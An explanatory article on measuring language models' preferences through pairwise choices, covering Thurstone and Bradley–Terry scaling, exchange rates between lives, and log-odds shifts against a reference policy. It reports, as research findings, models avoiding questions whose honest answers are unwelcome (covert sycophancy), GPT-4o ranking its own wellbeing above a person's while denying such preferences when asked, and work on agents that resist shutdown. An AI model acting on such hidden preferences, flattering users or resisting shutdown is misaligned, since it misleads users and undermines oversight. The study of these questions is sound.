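# Measuring an AI system's preferences through pairwise judgements and indifference responses

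## What it means to ask an AI system which of two things it prefers

Pairwise preference measurement is a method for finding out what an AI system tends to favour. Researchers show the system two options, record which one it picks, and repeat this many times and with many pairs. The method and much of its vocabulary come from economics and psychology, where the subjects are people. The AI systems studied are mostly large language models, programs that take in a text and compute what text is likely to come next. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons the results matter. A model may steer conversations towards tasks it favours or work less hard on the others, and its preferences may clash with those of its users. Preferences may also be a basis for claims about the welfare of AI systems.

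### From the prompt to the recorded answer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of options, described as observations about the state of the world, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" Option A might be "You receive a kayak" and Option B "You receive a horse", both of which are among the paper's example outcomes. The prompt ends with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". This makes the question a forced choice, because the model is not permitted to answer that neither option is better.

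A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose that "A" has a logit of 6, "B" has a logit of 5, and every other token's logit is low enough to ignore. The probability of "A" is then e^6 / (e^6 + e^5), or about 0.73. This probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, 6 − 5 = 1. The gap equals the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of "A" divided by the probability of "B".

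The software divides every logit by a setting called temperature, written T, before it computes the probabilities. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the probability of "A" rises to 0.88, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.62. As T approaches 0, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "A", the researchers record one choice of the kayak.

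One draw is weak evidence, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each prompt ten times in most of their experiments, at a temperature of 1.0. Ten is still a small sample. With a true probability of 0.73, anything from six to nine kayaks would be unremarkable. When they varied the settings on two models, the scores they fitted to the answers correlated above 0.99 across temperatures and were more sensitive to the number of samples. However, uniformly stretching the scale doesn't affect a correlation, so the raw percentages can still change with temperature, and the arithmetic above shows that they do.

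They also asked each question with the options swapped, so that the horse became Option A, and pooled the counts, because some models choose one letter more often, whatever it stands for. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used four wordings of each question and both option orders, and replaced fixed labels with randomly assigned identifiers. Both methods give a share for each pair, such as the kayak chosen in 14 of 20 answers.

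A system's *policy* is its probability of giving each possible response to a given prompt. The 73 to 27 split is a small part of one policy, and changing the temperature would change the policy. A *reference policy* is the policy a researcher chooses as a baseline for comparison, such as that of the same model before further training, or an even split between the two letters.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

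In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Thornley lists four dispositions that a preference for X over Y might involve: choosing X, feeling happier at the prospect of X, representing X as more rewarding, and judging that X is better. Only the first shows up directly in a record of choices, and Thornley uses it to define preference, so that an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X over Y. By this definition, a model that chooses a kayak over a horse practically every time prefers the kayak.

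Definitions of preference differ in how reliably an agent must choose X over Y to count as preferring X. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, uses the strictest possible standard, under which the agent prefers X only if it would choose X deterministically and lacks a preference if it chooses between X and Y by chance. By that standard, the 73 to 27 split shows no preference. Mazeika and colleagues instead record the probability of each choice, so a preference can be stronger or weaker.

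The strict reading fits Thornley's purpose, which is to design agents that do not resist shutdown by training them to choose at random between certain outcomes. It fits existing language models badly, because whether a model has a preference would depend on the temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model gives the same letter every time and would count as having a preference about nearly everything, while at a temperature of one, both letters keep some probability and the same model would count as having no preferences. The graded reading is more useful for measurement, but Thornley's account of the ways an agent can lack a preference is worth keeping.

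An agent is *indifferent* between two options if it lacks a preference and any improvement to either one, however small, would make it prefer that option. Thornley's example is a choice between two envelopes that each contain three dollar bills. Adding a fourth bill to one would make you prefer it. An agent has a *preferential gap* if it lacks a preference and some small improvement to one option would still leave it without a preference. For example, most people who have no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown would still have none if one salary rose by a dollar.

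Preferences are *complete* if, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They are *transitive* if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C always prefers A to C. The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent without it can lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one he prefers. A dealer can trade the same three stamps with him repeatedly and collect ten cents each time.

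If preferences are complete and transitive, a researcher can assign a number to each of a finite set of options so that the preferred option always has the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. Interpreting the distances between them requires further assumptions about how choices arise.

Assigning each option a number for its value doesn't work when someone has preferential gaps. In another of Thornley's examples, someone chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. If choosing at random meant equal value, pistachio would need the same number as both mint flavours, but their numbers must differ because the person prefers one to the other.

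### Stated and revealed preferences

The kayak question elicits a *stated* preference, because the model only reports which outcome it would favour and nobody receives a kayak. Researchers infer a *revealed* preference from what the system chooses in a situation. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model gives in reply to abstract prompts with its decisions in concrete scenarios. In one case, they asked in the abstract whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the concrete version, they told the model that it controlled a trolley heading for five people and asked whether it should change the track.

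Wang and colleagues object that the trolley scenario is as hypothetical as the principle. A model has no reason to infer that the trolley is real, so its answer is just another statement about what it would do. In their own experiments on 20 models, each model names its choice on the first line and then has to do that task. The tasks include converting a shorter or longer list of temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, answering one of two Quora questions, and starting on one of two pieces of professional work. They cut the professional work off at 300 tokens to save money, but the model didn't know this when it chose.

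This is a better test because the choice at least has a consequence, though it is harder to say how much of one. Economists make such designs work on people by attaching money to the answer, but here the only stake is the task itself. It is an open question whether a longer list of conversions burdens a language model in anything like the way it burdens a clerk, and researchers cannot assume the answer.

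The label "revealed" therefore covers two different procedures. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) use it for choices in written dilemmas, which Wang and colleagues would class as stated preferences. Still, moving from abstract comparisons to written dilemmas can change the results. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, once from direct comparisons and once from the dilemmas, with forced choices in both. For Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B-Instruct, the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the model was allowed to decline to choose in the direct comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, so part of the mismatch came from the format of the question.

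### The system's own choices and its judgement of what users like

Much of the machine-learning literature, including *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), uses "LLM preference" to mean a model's comparison of the quality of two responses. A developer shows a model two replies to the same request and asks which is better. The model often answers on behalf of an imagined user, and its choice need not match what it would write on its own. For the same reason, Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing a language model's own values with a reward model, a separate program that developers train on human feedback to score replies.

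What it means for an option to win a comparison depends on how the question is worded. Chawla and colleagues asked models which of two jokes is funnier and which of two American cities has the larger population. A consistent answer about the cities shows knowledge rather than a preference for one of them. In a third set of questions, about a runaway car, the model chose which person to sacrifice. The researchers recorded that person as the winner, so a high score there means the model is less inclined to protect that person.

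A model's own preferences can sometimes look like predictions of what the user would like. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which they call covert sycophancy. By their scores, a question rated high for uncomfortable truth would lose about six times in seven to an otherwise similar question at the baseline level. The ratings came from the models themselves, which agreed with one another only moderately. Training that rewards pleasing the user is one possible cause of the avoidance. If preference is defined by choice, the avoidance is still the model's own preference, whatever its cause. But a researcher would be wrong to treat these choices as forecasts of user satisfaction, because nobody asked the models what the user would like.

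The prompt can also assign a role. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to play different politicians, the scores for a simulated Bernie Sanders and a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. This roughly fits *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), which holds that suitable behaviour for a chatbot depends on its role, so a comedy-writing assistant and a teaching assistant ought to produce different things. Because a measured preference belongs to a model under a given prompt, a reported result is incomplete without the prompt.

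### Why researchers use pairs

Scores out of ten are simpler to ask for, but they can be compared only if the scale stays fixed from one question to the next. Nothing guarantees that a seven for a kayak means the same as a seven for a carbon tax. Economists faced this problem a century ago, when Vilfredo Pareto argued that because nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things.

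Comparison is also often the easier task. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models with human feedback, Lambert uses the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. Few people could say what score either poem deserves, or write a better one on demand, but most can say which they like more.

A list of 500 outcomes, the size that Mazeika and colleagues used, contains 124,750 pairs, so they had to select the most informative ones. A single forced choice also provides very little information because, as Mahajan and colleagues point out, it combines strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty into one result. Repeating the comparison recovers some information about strength but does not separate indifference from uncertainty.

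### Preference without an inner life

None of this has to imply that a language model wants a kayak. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without mental states. Most economists did not go that far, and philosophers still disagree about what the word implies. Those who take preferences to be states of mind deny that machines have them, but accept that a machine's behaviour may show the pattern of choices between better and worse options. The disagreement also applies to verbal answers. One can treat "I would prefer the kayak" as a report by a speaker with special access to its own mind or as one more piece of behaviour, and measurement requires only the behaviour.

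Chawla and colleagues explicitly take this view. They use "preferences" to mean that a model's behaviour looks *as if* preference orderings had generated it, and they make no claim about the mechanism. Wang and colleagues likewise describe preferences as dispositions to choose, which lets them set consciousness aside. Mazeika and colleagues go further and conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", largely because bigger models make more coherent choices. But we would also expect coherent choices under the as-if reading, so coherence alone is not enough to decide between the two.

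A better test is whether the pattern helps explain anything outside the questionnaire. In one such test, reported in the LessWrong post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, models changed the quality of their work when the prompt urged them to try harder, but not when good work would bring about outcomes they had said they preferred. This result is a reason to keep to the modest reading until there is evidence for a stronger one.

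Philosophers also object to any definition of preference based on choice, because a choice depends on beliefs as well as values. A model that would rather become a technology executive than a fry cook may value the work itself, or may only associate the title with good things that follow from it, and its answers would be the same in both cases.

Even on the modest reading, the results need interpretation. A split of 73 to 27 shows a lean only relative to a baseline, which the researcher has to choose. A model that declines to choose between the kayak and the horse may be indifferent, may have a preferential gap, or may be avoiding the question. Any score fitted to the answers relies on a statistical model of choice, usually one developed for people or contests, so the researcher also has to check which of its assumptions hold for a language model.

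## Turning pairwise answers into a scale of preference

Suppose a language model picks a kayak over a horse in 80% of its answers, and the horse over a cloud storage account in 70%. These percentages rank the three options but don't yet place them on a scale with meaningful distances. To build the scale, researchers assume a rule that links the distance between two options to the probability of choosing one over the other, then find the scores that best fit the answers. Two such rules, both decades older than language models, are in common use.

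### The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published his model in 1927. It is a random utility model, which means that each option has a fixed value plus some random noise, and the option with the higher total wins. In Thurstone's version the noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The total for option x has a mean, μ(x), and a standard deviation, σ(x), which describes how much the total varies from one occasion to the next. If the noise in x is independent of the noise in y, the difference between the two totals also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). Option x wins whenever this difference is above zero, so

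P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Equal means give Φ(0), which is 50%. In the simplest version every option has the same amount of noise. The denominator is then the same for every pair, and researchers can set it to 1.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the other model in 1952. It gives each option a single score, s, and

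P(x over y) = e^s(x) / (e^s(x) + e^s(y))

The log-odds of choosing x over y therefore equal s(x) − s(y). This is also a random utility model, but its noise has a slightly different distribution.

The Bradley–Terry formula has the same form as the one that turns the logits of "A" and "B" into probabilities. It can fit any split of answers on a single pair, but with more pairs it assumes that the kayak keeps the same score whatever the other option is. Because of the link with logits, the unit of the scale depends on the temperature. For a given prompt, halving the temperature would double the fitted gap between the kayak and the horse, even though the language model had not changed.

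### A prediction that can fail

In the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% share means a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, between the kayak and the horse. A 70% share means a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, between the horse and the storage account. The gap between the kayak and the storage account is the sum of these, 2.23, which corresponds to a share of about 90%. The equal-noise Thurstone model works the same way. Its gaps are 0.84 and 0.52, their unrounded sum is 1.37, and Φ(1.37) is about 91%.

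Both predictions concern a comparison that nobody has made yet, so the models can be tested. If researchers ask about the kayak and the storage account and the kayak wins 90% of the time, the predictions hold. If it wins only 60% of the time, no set of scores can match all three shares. The ranking would still be consistent, with the kayak first and the storage account last, but the distances implied by the three shares would not add up.

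Telling 90% from 91% would take thousands of answers, so the choice between the two formulas rarely matters much. The assumption of equal noise matters more. If the storage account had three times as much noise as the other two options, Thurstone's formula would predict 82% instead of 91%. If the horse had three times as much noise instead, the formula would predict 99.9%. A Thurstone model with a separate variance for each option can match any share from just above 70% to just below 100% in this example, so three options hardly test it. The model becomes testable with longer lists, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of options. With 500 options, 1,000 adjustable numbers have to fit 124,750 pairs.

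### Fitting the scores

With so many pairs, no set of scores will match every share exactly. The usual compromise is the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of scores that makes the recorded answers most probable. Suppose the kayak beat the horse in eight answers out of ten. If the two had equal scores, each answer would have a probability of 0.5, and that exact series of answers would have a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.001. A Bradley–Terry gap of 1.39 would give the kayak a 0.8 chance of winning each comparison, and the probability of the series would be 0.8^8 × 0.2^2, or about 0.007. No other gap gives a higher figure, so 1.39 is the estimate. For many pairs, the software multiplies the probabilities of all the answers and adjusts the scores together until the product stops rising.

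Suppose the kayak beat the horse in eight answers out of ten, the horse beat the storage account in seven, and the kayak beat the storage account in only seven. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores imply win rates of 71%, 61% and 79%, each about nine percentage points from the observed rate. Gaps that size could easily be chance with ten answers per pair, but with a thousand they would be strong evidence against the model. The software would report scores in either case, so researchers have to check the fit separately.

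Unanimous answers also make it hard to estimate the gap between two options. If the kayak wins ten times out of ten, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so that pair alone sets no upper limit on the gap. A true rate of 80% would produce ten wins in a row about one time in ten, and a rate of 99.9% would do so nearly always. Unanimous answers are common in practice. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to choose between descriptions of how an AI might teach, ten times for each pair, and in about 74% of pairs it chose the same description every time. Most of the information about distances in such data comes from the minority of pairs with split answers.

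### What *Utility Engineering* found

In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues applied the Thurstone model to language models on a large scale. They used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving ten dollars to an asteroid impact, and reported results for 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models, though an appendix lists 28 open-source ones. They asked forced-choice questions with the outcomes in both orders, usually ten times per prompt. The Thurstone model gave each outcome its own mean and variance. All the language models date from 2024 or earlier, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the most capable, so the results describe systems much less capable than those of 2026.

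The researchers began with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often. They fitted the model, then chose new pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted means and few comparisons so far. They repeated the fitting and selection several times. This method concentrates on pairs where answers are likely to be split, which are the informative ones.

In their main results, Mazeika and colleagues compare language models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. Higher-scoring models chose the same outcome more consistently across repeats and option orders. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign that preferences become more complete, but that doesn't follow, because a system that valued half of its options equally might choose inconsistently between them and still have complete preferences. A forced choice also cannot reveal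 a preferential gap, because the prompt rules out the answer that would express one.

The result on cycles is stronger. A cycle is a circular set of preferences, like the stamp collector's. Three options give three pairs and eight possible sets of answers, two of which are cycles, so answering by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time. For the largest language models, the rate was below 1%. Autenrieth found a similarly low rate in a newer system, GPT-5.1, with 22 cycles in 10,000 random triples.

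These low rates are good evidence of a stable broad order. They are weaker evidence about options that are close together, because three outcomes picked at random will often differ enormously in value, as an asteroid impact and a kayak do, and even a coarse scale can rank them. Autenrieth's list was also designed to include widely differing options, with each teaching principle appearing in a version that followed it, a neutral version and a version that contradicted it. Portraying Western culture as superior received the lowest score.

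Mazeika and colleagues measured fit by testing whether the fitted scores predicted the language model's choice in each pair, and found that accuracy rose steadily with capability. Autenrieth's scores for GPT-5.1 predicted the winner in 93% of pairs, although he had fitted them to those same pairs. Both measures check only the winner, so a predicted 90% share for the kayak counts as correct even if the actual share is 55%. High accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence for the ranking than for the distances between scores.

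The best evidence about the distances between scores comes from a test in which Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If the distances fit the economic theory of choice under risk, a lottery's score should equal the average of its outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two shrank as language models became more capable. The same happened when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as when the lottery was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and the outcomes were particular candidates winning it. This suggests that the distances contain real information. The test is not very demanding, though, because any sensible system would place a lottery somewhere between its best and worst outcomes.

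They also trained a linear probe, a simple predictor that takes a language model's internal activations as input, to estimate the mean and variance of each outcome. In larger language models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the fitted scores did. The activations therefore contain information about the ranking, though a probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use when choosing. More capable language models also had more similar scores, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data.

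### Exchange rates between lives

The paper's most striking claims are about how many lives of one group a language model treats as equal to one life of another. To obtain these figures, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that consist of a quantity N of some good, such as lives in a particular country, and fitted Thurstone scores to them as before. They then fitted a curve to the scores for each good:

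U(N) = a ln(N) + b

On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of the quantity N adds the same amount to a good's score. The exchange rate between two goods is the pair of quantities that gives them equal scores on their curves. The researchers left out goods whose scores did not follow the curve closely.

By this method, GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, Chinese lives above American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

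A rate as extreme as ten to one can come from a slight bias. When two curves have the same slope a, the rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), where b₁ and b₂ are their b values. Suppose the noise is such that the denominator in Thurstone's formula is 1. With a slope of 0.5, a rate of ten to one means that the system would choose one Japanese life over one American life about 88% of the time. With a slope of 0.1, the same rate means it would do so only about 59% of the time. In the second case, the system slightly favors one country and barely responds to the number of people saved. That insensitivity to numbers may be worrying in itself, but it is a different fault from valuing an American life at a tenth of a Japanese life.

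Critics of the paper objected that the rates rest on forced answers to unusual questions. A respondent who thought both options were a poor basis for a choice would still have to give a letter, which might have little to do with the advice they would give in a real emergency. Respondents must also choose the preferable state of the world without being told what happens to the people in the other option. Mazeika and colleagues reply that forced choices are a standard method in economics and that random utility models represent indifference correctly. An indifferent system might pick at random or always pick "A". Either habit produces an even split once researchers pool the answers from both orders of the options, so the utility model assigns the two options equal scores.

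This reply answers part of the objection. If GPT-4o had been choosing by coin flip or by letter, the exchange rates would have been close to one to one, so something in the content of the options must have influenced its answers. But that influence need not be a preference that exists outside the experiment. A system could regard two lives as equal and, when forced to choose, decide by some incidental association with the names of the countries. If it did so consistently, its answers would look the same as those produced by a weak preference. An even split is also ambiguous, because it can come from equal value or from a preferential gap, and the Thurstone model would record both as equal value.

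Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much the forced format matters. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries. When a five-point scale included "No preference" as its midpoint, GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time. A hierarchy of countries appeared only when they removed the midpoint, which left no way to give an equal answer. The researchers compared one life with one life and averaged the ratings instead of fitting curves, so this does not retest the ten-to-one figure. It is harder to tell whether GPT-4o values the lives equally or has only learned to say so.

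In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rates carry over to other settings. They gave five language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices as a bare question and as part of four writing tasks, such as a news article or a Reddit post. They fitted a separate Thurstone model for each setting by maximum likelihood. The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but the exchange rates changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest, and for rates between money and human life the figure was 1.89.

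These rates are not directly comparable with those in *Utility Engineering*, because Trhlik and colleagues divide one score by another without using curves. Adding the same constant to every mean leaves all of Thurstone's predictions unchanged, so a ratio of scores is meaningful only relative to a chosen zero point. Trhlik and colleagues chose "no change". Some of the spread is noise, since the highest of five uncertain estimates will always exceed the lowest. Even so, the contrast between the varying rates and the stable ranking suggests that researchers should trust the order of the outcomes much more than the rates of exchange between them.

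### The assumptions behind the scale

The scores and the exchange rates depend on six assumptions, which hold to different degrees for language models:

- Every answer ranks the options. The formulas above have only two results, x wins or y wins, so a refusal or an answer of "neither" has no place in them. Researchers have to forbid such answers, discard them or convert them into something else.

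- Labels do not matter. The score is supposed to belong to the kayak, wherever it appears and whichever letter stands for it. Mazeika and colleagues found that letters do affect some answers, which they interpret as a way of expressing indifference.

- One scale lies behind all the answers. The kayak has the same score against the horse as against an asteroid impact, and the same considerations apply in every comparison. Good accuracy in picking winners is compatible with this but does not establish it.

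- The noise in one option is independent of the noise in the other. This is doubtful when options resemble each other. Receiving $500,000 and receiving $510,000 would do almost equally well against a furnished apartment in New York, so the model gives them nearly equal scores and predicts a nearly even split between them. A system that can read numbers should take the larger sum every time, because whatever raises or lowers the appeal of money affects both amounts together.

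- Other options are irrelevant. Adding a storage account to the menu should not change how the system values the kayak and the horse. In the version of the Bradley–Terry model for longer menus, the odds between the kayak and the horse stay exactly the same. Questions with two options cannot test this, but it matters as soon as someone uses the scores to predict a choice among many, as Mazeika and colleagues do for open-ended questions.

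- Repeated answers are independent. Maximum likelihood multiplies their probabilities as if each one were new evidence. If researchers ask each question in a fresh conversation, ten answers to the same prompt are indeed separate draws from the same policy. They are good evidence about that prompt, but they share any quirk in its wording, and a thousand more answers would only measure the quirk more precisely.

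## Measuring preference as a departure from a reference policy

In the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, an even split is neutral and any other share counts as a preference. This baseline suits a question with two interchangeable letters but suits other choices badly. Most chatbots answer far more requests than they refuse, so a 60% answer rate is hard to interpret on its own. A researcher can learn more by choosing a reference policy and measuring how the system departs from it.

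The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. Developers train the chatbot to earn a high reward, which is the score a reward model gives its responses, and penalise it for moving away from its starting policy. The reward and the starting policy together determine the policy that this training aims for. A researcher who knows both policies can also work backwards to a reward that would account for the difference between them.

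### From a reward to a policy

Take one prompt and a list of possible responses. Let q(y) be the reference policy's probability of giving response y, p(y) the system's probability, and r(y) the reward. The KL divergence of the system from the reference is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) ln[ p(y) / q(y) ]

where the sum runs over all the responses. This is the average of the log-ratio, ln[p(y)/q(y)], weighted by the system's own probabilities. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training aims for the policy p that maximises

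Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p, q)

The sum is the average reward, and the positive number β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference. The smaller β is, the further the system can move from the reference to increase its reward.

To find the best policy, write the whole expression as one sum with −β outside:

−β Σ p(y) { ln[ p(y) / q(y) ] − r(y)/β }

Now build a new policy, g, by multiplying each reference probability by e^(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

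g(y) = q(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ q(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y)/β = ln[g(y)/q(y)] + ln Z. When we substitute this into the braces, q(y) cancels and ln[p(y)/g(y)] − ln Z remains. Since the probabilities p(y) add up to 1, the expression to maximise becomes

β ln Z − β KL(p, g)

Z depends only on the reward, the reference and β, so the system can improve its policy p only by reducing KL(p, g). This reaches its minimum of zero when p and g are the same policy. The best policy is therefore g, which gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the same derivation in smaller steps.

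### From a policy back to a reward

If the system's policy is the best one, then p equals g, and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln[ p(y) / q(y) ] + β ln Z

For free text, nobody can compute Z exactly, because the sum covers every possible response. But Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β { ln[ p(y₁) / q(y₁) ] − ln[ p(y₂) / q(y₂) ] }

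The expression in braces, called the *log-odds shift*, equals the system's log-odds of giving y₁ rather than y₂, minus the reference policy's log-odds. Computing it requires only four probabilities, two from each policy.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the use of the log-ratio as a reward. Developers had previously fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then trained the language model against it. The paper substitutes the expression above for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ then depends only on β, the reference and the language model in training, so developers can train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper calls β ln[p(y)/q(y)] an implicit reward because the language model defines it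 without producing a score.

Their method starts with known comparisons and trains the policy to fit them. To measure preferences, we instead start with a trained policy and infer what it favours.

### A system that answers, refuses or warns

Suppose a user asks for risky medical advice. A chatbot can answer, refuse, or warn the user and suggest seeing a doctor. Researchers compare the current system with an earlier version:

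| Response | Reference | System | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Refuse | 30% | 10% | −1.10 |
| Warn | 10% | 30% | +1.10 |

The system is twice as likely to answer as to warn, but the reference policy is six times as likely to answer as to warn, so the odds of a warning relative to an answer have tripled. This raises the log-odds of warning relative to answering by ln 3, or about 1.10, so the implicit reward for warning is 1.10β higher than for answering. It is 2.20β higher than for refusing.

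The policy can also be calculated from the rewards. If β is 1 and the log-ratios are the rewards, multiplying the reference probabilities by e^0, e^−1.10 and e^1.10 gives the system's policy of 60%, 10% and 30%. Warning has the highest reward, but warning every time would be a worse policy. The average reward would rise from 0.22 to 1.10, but the penalty for KL divergence would rise by more, from 0.22 to 2.30.

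The KL divergence of 0.22 nats measures the size of the departure but not its direction. Each response drawn from the system adds, on average, this amount to the log-odds that the responses came from the system rather than the reference. Ten responses add about 2.2, which turns even odds into about nine to one.

Estimating the direction takes more data. If researchers drew 100 responses from each policy and got exactly the percentages in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the shift towards warning would run from about 0.3 to 1.9. Most of the uncertainty comes from the reference sample, which would contain only ten warnings. Researchers with access to the models can avoid this problem by computing the probability of a fixed response directly.

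A shift can be positive even when the response has become less common. Suppose the reference gives each of two responses 10% of the time, and the system gives them 5% and 1% of the time. The log-odds have shifted by ln 5 towards the first response, even though its probability has halved. Lambert describes this happening in direct preference optimisation, which can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, so comparing only two responses can miss the largest change.

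### When "no preference" is a possible answer

The same method works for pairwise questions that allow "no preference" as an answer. Suppose the system picks the kayak in 45% of its answers and the horse in 45%, and reports no preference in 10%. The reference policy gives these answers 10%, 10% and 80% of the time, respectively.

Both policies choose the kayak as often as the horse, so the log-odds between the two are zero in each and the shift is zero. Yet the policies differ greatly. The KL divergence is

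0.45 ln(0.45/0.10) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.10) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.80) ≈ 1.15 nats

This divergence is about five times that in the medical example. All of it comes from decisiveness, meaning how often a system names one of the options. The system names one in 90% of its answers, and the reference policy does in 20%.

KL divergence is exactly the sum of a decisiveness part and a direction part. The decisiveness part compares only the rates of choosing and not choosing. It equals 0.90 ln(0.90/0.20) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.80), which is again 1.15. The direction part compares how the two policies divide their choices between the kayak and the horse, and is multiplied by the share of answers in which the system makes a choice. It is zero here because both policies divide their choices the same way. If the system had picked the kayak 80% of the time and the horse 10%, the decisiveness part would still be 1.15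 and the direction part would be 0.31.

A forced-choice question could have hidden the departure completely, because both policies might have split their answers evenly. If researchers reported only the KL divergence, a reader could mistake the 1.15 nats for a strong new preference for one option. Researchers should therefore report decisiveness and direction separately.

The implicit reward for naming either option is 3.58β higher than for reporting no preference. This could mean that the system cares more about kayaks and horses than the reference does, but training a model to stop avoiding questions would produce the same result. Statistical models for ties represent the no-preference answer in other ways, but they don't resolve this ambiguity.

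### The same formula in economics

Economists arrived at the same formula from a different problem. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study a person who doesn't know exactly what each option is worth and has to pay to find out. One of their examples is a commuter choosing between a red bus, a blue bus and a train. The commuter knows how long the train takes but not whether the buses are fast, and could check a timetable or ask around. The cost of doing so is λ times the expected reduction in uncertainty, which Matějka and McKay measure by Shannon entropy. For a commuter who gathers information in the best way, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

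(prior weight of the option) × e^(payoff/λ)

This formula is the policy g with λ replacing β and the prior weights replacing the reference. If the options look the same to the commuter beforehand, the weights are equal and the formula reduces to the standard logit model, which for two options is Bradley–Terry. As with β, only the ratio of payoff to λ matters, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving λ.

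However, each prior weight is the commuter's own probability of picking that option, averaged over all the circumstances they thought possible, and it changes with their beliefs and with λ. An earlier version of a chatbot, by contrast, is a baseline that the researcher chooses. The system's own average policy across many versions of a question with different payoffs would be closer to Matějka and McKay's prior weights. That average would include any habit of answering "A" regardless of what it stands for, and this habit can also serve as a baseline by itself.

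The exponential form also depends on how we measure the cost. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other measures of the cost of information lead to other random utility models. Likewise, if training penalised departures by something other than KL divergence, the log-ratio would generally be the wrong formula for the reward.

### Choosing the reference

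The shift can change direction depending on the reference. In the medical example, the system's odds shifted towards warning relative to its earlier version. The shift is 0.69 towards answering relative to uniform chance, which gives each response a probability of one-third. It is 1.79 towards answering relative to a hypothetical panel of doctors who would answer 20% of the time, refuse 20% and warn 60%. All three results are correct because each compares the system with a different reference.

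| Reference | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | What did all the later training change? | Leanings from pretraining drop out |
| Earlier checkpoint | What did one stage of training change? | Side effects of that stage count too |
| Written specification | Where does the system depart from its developer's instructions? | Someone has to turn prose into probabilities |
| Human panel | Where do its choices differ from people's? | A split panel reflects differences between people |
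| Uniform chance | What does it choose more often than a random pick would? | The result depends on how the researcher lists the options |

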